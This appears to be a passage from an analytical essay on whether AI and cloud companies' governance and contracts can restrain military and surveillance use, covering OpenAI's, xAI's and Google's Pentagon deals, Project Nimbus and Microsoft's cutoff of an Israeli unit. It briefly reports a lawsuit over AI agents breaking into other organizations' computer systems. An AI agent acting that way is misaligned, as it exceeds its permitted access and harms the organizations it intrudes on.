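| A San Francisco court settles disputes over California's conditions | Gives the state somewhere to sue |

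Delaware's ordinary rule lets the directors of a public benefit corporation weigh profit against the public benefit, so the first condition is unusually strict. But Bracy notes that the company's articles don't define "safety and security". The phrase probably covers a model that might malfunction in a weapon, but it may not cover one that works correctly and helps a government watch its citizens. The directors could also say that supplying the armed forces serves the mission. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues similarly that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models".

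A state attorney general is harder for the Pentagon to pressure than a trustee or a director, because the office doesn't depend on OpenAI's revenue or on federal contracts. California showed it was willing to take OpenAI to court in November 2026, when it sued the company over its agents' break-ins to other organizations' computer systems. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. The suit is about those incidents, so it won't establish whether the 2025 conditions can protect a clause in a military contract.

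Some critics doubt that the foundation would use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called its control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 is partial evidence against Weissman's claim. The nonprofit's board used its strongest power, but it took Altman back within days because most of the staff threatened to leave.

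OpenAI's account of its Pentagon deal mentions neither the foundation nor the safety committee. They may have approved the deal, or nobody may have asked them. The committee's minutes for February 2026 would help settle this.

### The agreement of February 27

OpenAI and the Pentagon were still "not close" four days before their deal, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The Pentagon had revived the talks because it might soon need a replacement for Claude. They agreed to the deal on February 27, within hours of the sanctions on Anthropic. Altman later called it "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

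OpenAI published part of the contract the next day. The excerpt opens by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and lists the laws that intelligence work must follow.

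Some of OpenAI's staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Altman apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". On March 2 OpenAI announced new wording that forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

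OpenAI says it will not give up three limits on the Pentagon's use of its models, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It relies on technical controls as well as the contract to enforce them. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates and updates, and its own security-cleared staff work alongside the military's. OpenAI says these arrangements let it verify that the Pentagon respects the limits, and that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke them.

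For these reasons, OpenAI claims its protection is stronger than Anthropic's was. It may be right about detection, since Anthropic could not see military users' requests. But it is less clear that OpenAI can refuse a request, whereas Lundbeck could both review and refuse orders.

### How much the wording restricts

The most detailed criticism was *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who had consulted an expert in national security law. They argued that the weapons clause forbids only what law or policy already forbids, and that the main policy, a Pentagon directive, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate". The department interprets the directive and can rewrite it.

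OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, but the published text only partly supports this. The sentence about testing weapons gives the directive's date, January 2023, while the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" in general. The critics add that the opening permission refers only to "applicable law", and that the later clauses may not override it.

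They also reject OpenAI's claim that keeping its models in the cloud rules out autonomous weapons. A human pilot can steer a drone from another continent, and software in a data center could do the same.

The March wording addresses much of what they wrote about surveillance. Their main example was an agency buying data on millions of Americans and having an AI search it, which American law largely permits. The amended contract forbids this if it is deliberate. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave a gap, because agencies can lawfully keep data on Americans that they pick up while spying on foreigners. Excluding the NSA narrows that gap considerably.

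OpenAI got a meaningful limit on surveillance and a much weaker one on weapons. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* noted that Altman's commitment to "human responsibility for the use of force" also stopped short of Anthropic's limit and closely followed existing Pentagon policy.

The critics thought OpenAI's limits could work only if its safety software is allowed to block lawful requests. OpenAI says it keeps "full control" of that software, but the wording it published does not grant this. The amended contract, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, may settle the question in a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out the whole section.

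In another document from the same lawsuit, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the clause and that the final contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing marked the document as a draft. OpenAI's denial is fairly credible because it is specific and the full contract would disprove it if it were false, but the public has only the two conflicting accounts.

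The Pentagon's urgency and OpenAI's willingness to accept the general permission seem to have decided the first agreement. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that defense officials say they don't want mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons either, but refuse to let companies have the final say. Limits that mostly restate the law leave the final say with the government. Publicity improved OpenAI's terms in three days. The foundation's votes had no visible effect on either version.

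### xAI accepts first

Elon Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems by February 23, the day before Hegseth met Amodei. Until then, Claude had been the only model on those systems, and officials admitted that replacing it would be very difficult. But Hegseth could now tell Anthropic that another supplier had agreed.

xAI became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Lichtenberg names Musk among the founders whose share structures, with extra votes for some holders, Anthropic's resembles. That kind of control would have protected Musk if he had refused the Pentagon, but he does not seem to have wanted to. SpaceX also launches rockets for the Pentagon and NASA, so a quarrel over xAI's model, Grok, could have endangered a much bigger business.

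The founder's preference is the most likely explanation, though xAI did not respond when Axios asked for comment. Its classified contract may contain unpublished limits. The xAI papers released to The Intercept have no section on oversight, but they don't include that contract.

### Google before and after Maven

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have voting control of its listed parent, Alphabet. They had it both in 2018, when Google gave up a military contract after staff protests, and in 2026, when it went ahead with one despite similar protests.

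Google's 2018 contract with the Pentagon was for Project Maven. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) describes how Google used machine learning to identify objects in images, which the Pentagon wanted for analyzing drone footage as part of choosing targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract, and several resigned. Management resisted at first, then decided not to renew it. Google also published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

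In February 2025 Google removed that pledge from its website. A year later it still withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. But in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They argued that the company would otherwise have no way to know about harmful uses or stop them. The letter later gathered about a thousand signatures. Google replied in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

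Google defends the deal as providing access to its ordinary commercial models on standard terms. It says it still supports the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight". The contract contains similar wording, but lawyers who spoke to Nolan doubted that it binds the Pentagon. Google also gave up any right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called its terms "shameful".

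| Contract | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Control over safety filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Lethal autonomous warfare forbidden | Mass surveillance forbidden | Anthropic could not see or block military use |
| OpenAI, as amended in March | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control | Intentional surveillance forbidden, including with purchased data | OpenAI says it keeps full control |
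| Google | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance | Google must change them if the government asks |
| xAI | No published limit | No published limit | Unknown |

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's deal lacked even that guarantee. He added that Google has to remove any filter that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. He cautioned that OpenAI has published less of its contract, so other clauses might undermine its assurances too.

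Google's founders had voting control both in 2018, when the company gave way to its staff, and in 2026, when it did not, so their control can't explain the difference. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that Google had closed many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that staff had used to organize. Some employees did not know about the new deal because management never clearly announced it.

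Google could also point to OpenAI and xAI, which had already accepted the term, and to the sanctions on the one company that had refused. In 2018 it could let Maven lapse without a comparable penalty. All these changes came before the April deal, so nobody can say how much each contributed. OpenAI's experience suggests that secrecy helped Google's management. Staff and customers won new wording at OpenAI within days of a very public deal, while Google's deal attracted much less attention.

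### Project Nimbus

Under Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. According to an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, the contract bars both companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service. Israel reportedly asked for this term because it expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in the West Bank and Gaza. The investigation, which The Wire also carried, used leaked papers from Israel's finance ministry, including a finalised version of the contract.

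If the papers are accurate, Google and Amazon gave up more than the companies that accepted the Pentagon's any-lawful-use term. That term still excludes unlawful uses. The Israeli clause would stop a supplier from withdrawing the service even after finding a clear breach of its own policies.

The contract's wording seems to have determined the outcome in advance. Google's founders control its votes and Amazon is an ordinary listed company, yet both are said to have signed the same clause. After that, a board that changed its mind would have had to break the contract. Evidence is missing on what each company asked for during the negotiations, which would show whether either resisted, and on whether the signed contract contains exceptions that the reporters did not describe.

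### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

Microsoft had kept its standard terms for Israel's defense ministry. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said its terms forbid this kind of use.

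In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had cut off some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers had looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, because the company does not open customers' files in this type of investigation.

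Microsoft's promise of privacy therefore made its ban on surveillance hard to enforce. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that the company "could not access". Without the leak, Microsoft might never have learned about the breach. A supplier to a classified network would be even less likely to learn of a breach from a leak, since people who reveal such work can go to prison.

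Israel's military did not comment on the record at the time. According to Lawfare, unnamed officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit involved, Unit 8200, had expected the decision and backed up its data beforehand. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but seven weeks was enough time to copy the data. Microsoft may have enforced its term without preventing the surveillance, much as executions continued even though drug makers held to their terms.

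Microsoft is a listed company with no founder holding extra votes and no trust or foundation above its board, but it enforced its terms against a state. Publicity seems to have mattered most, because the review began with a newspaper story. The contract mattered too, since Microsoft could act under its existing terms, whereas Google and Amazon had reportedly signed away that right. Employees may have added some pressure, as Smith addressed his explanation to them and wrote that he knew many of them cared about the subject.

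The decision was also fairly cheap, because one unit of a foreign ministry can provide only a tiny part of Microsoft's revenue, and Smith wrote that the company would go on protecting the cybersecurity of Israel and other countries in the region. He also gave a commercial reason for the decision, that customers need to trust Microsoft with their data. Microsoft has published nothing that shows whether its directors discussed the likely cost or whether Israel threatened to take other business away.

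The Pentagon is a much more powerful customer, and Microsoft accepted its terms. In May 2026 the department announced deals with Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, SpaceX and three other companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks, according to a Just Security article quoted in beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Smith had written that Microsoft refuses to help with mass surveillance of civilians "in every country around the world". But American agencies can lawfully buy data on millions of people and search it with AI. If Microsoft's contract has no separate limit on this, cutting off the Pentagon for doing it would be much harder than cutting off Unit 8200 was.
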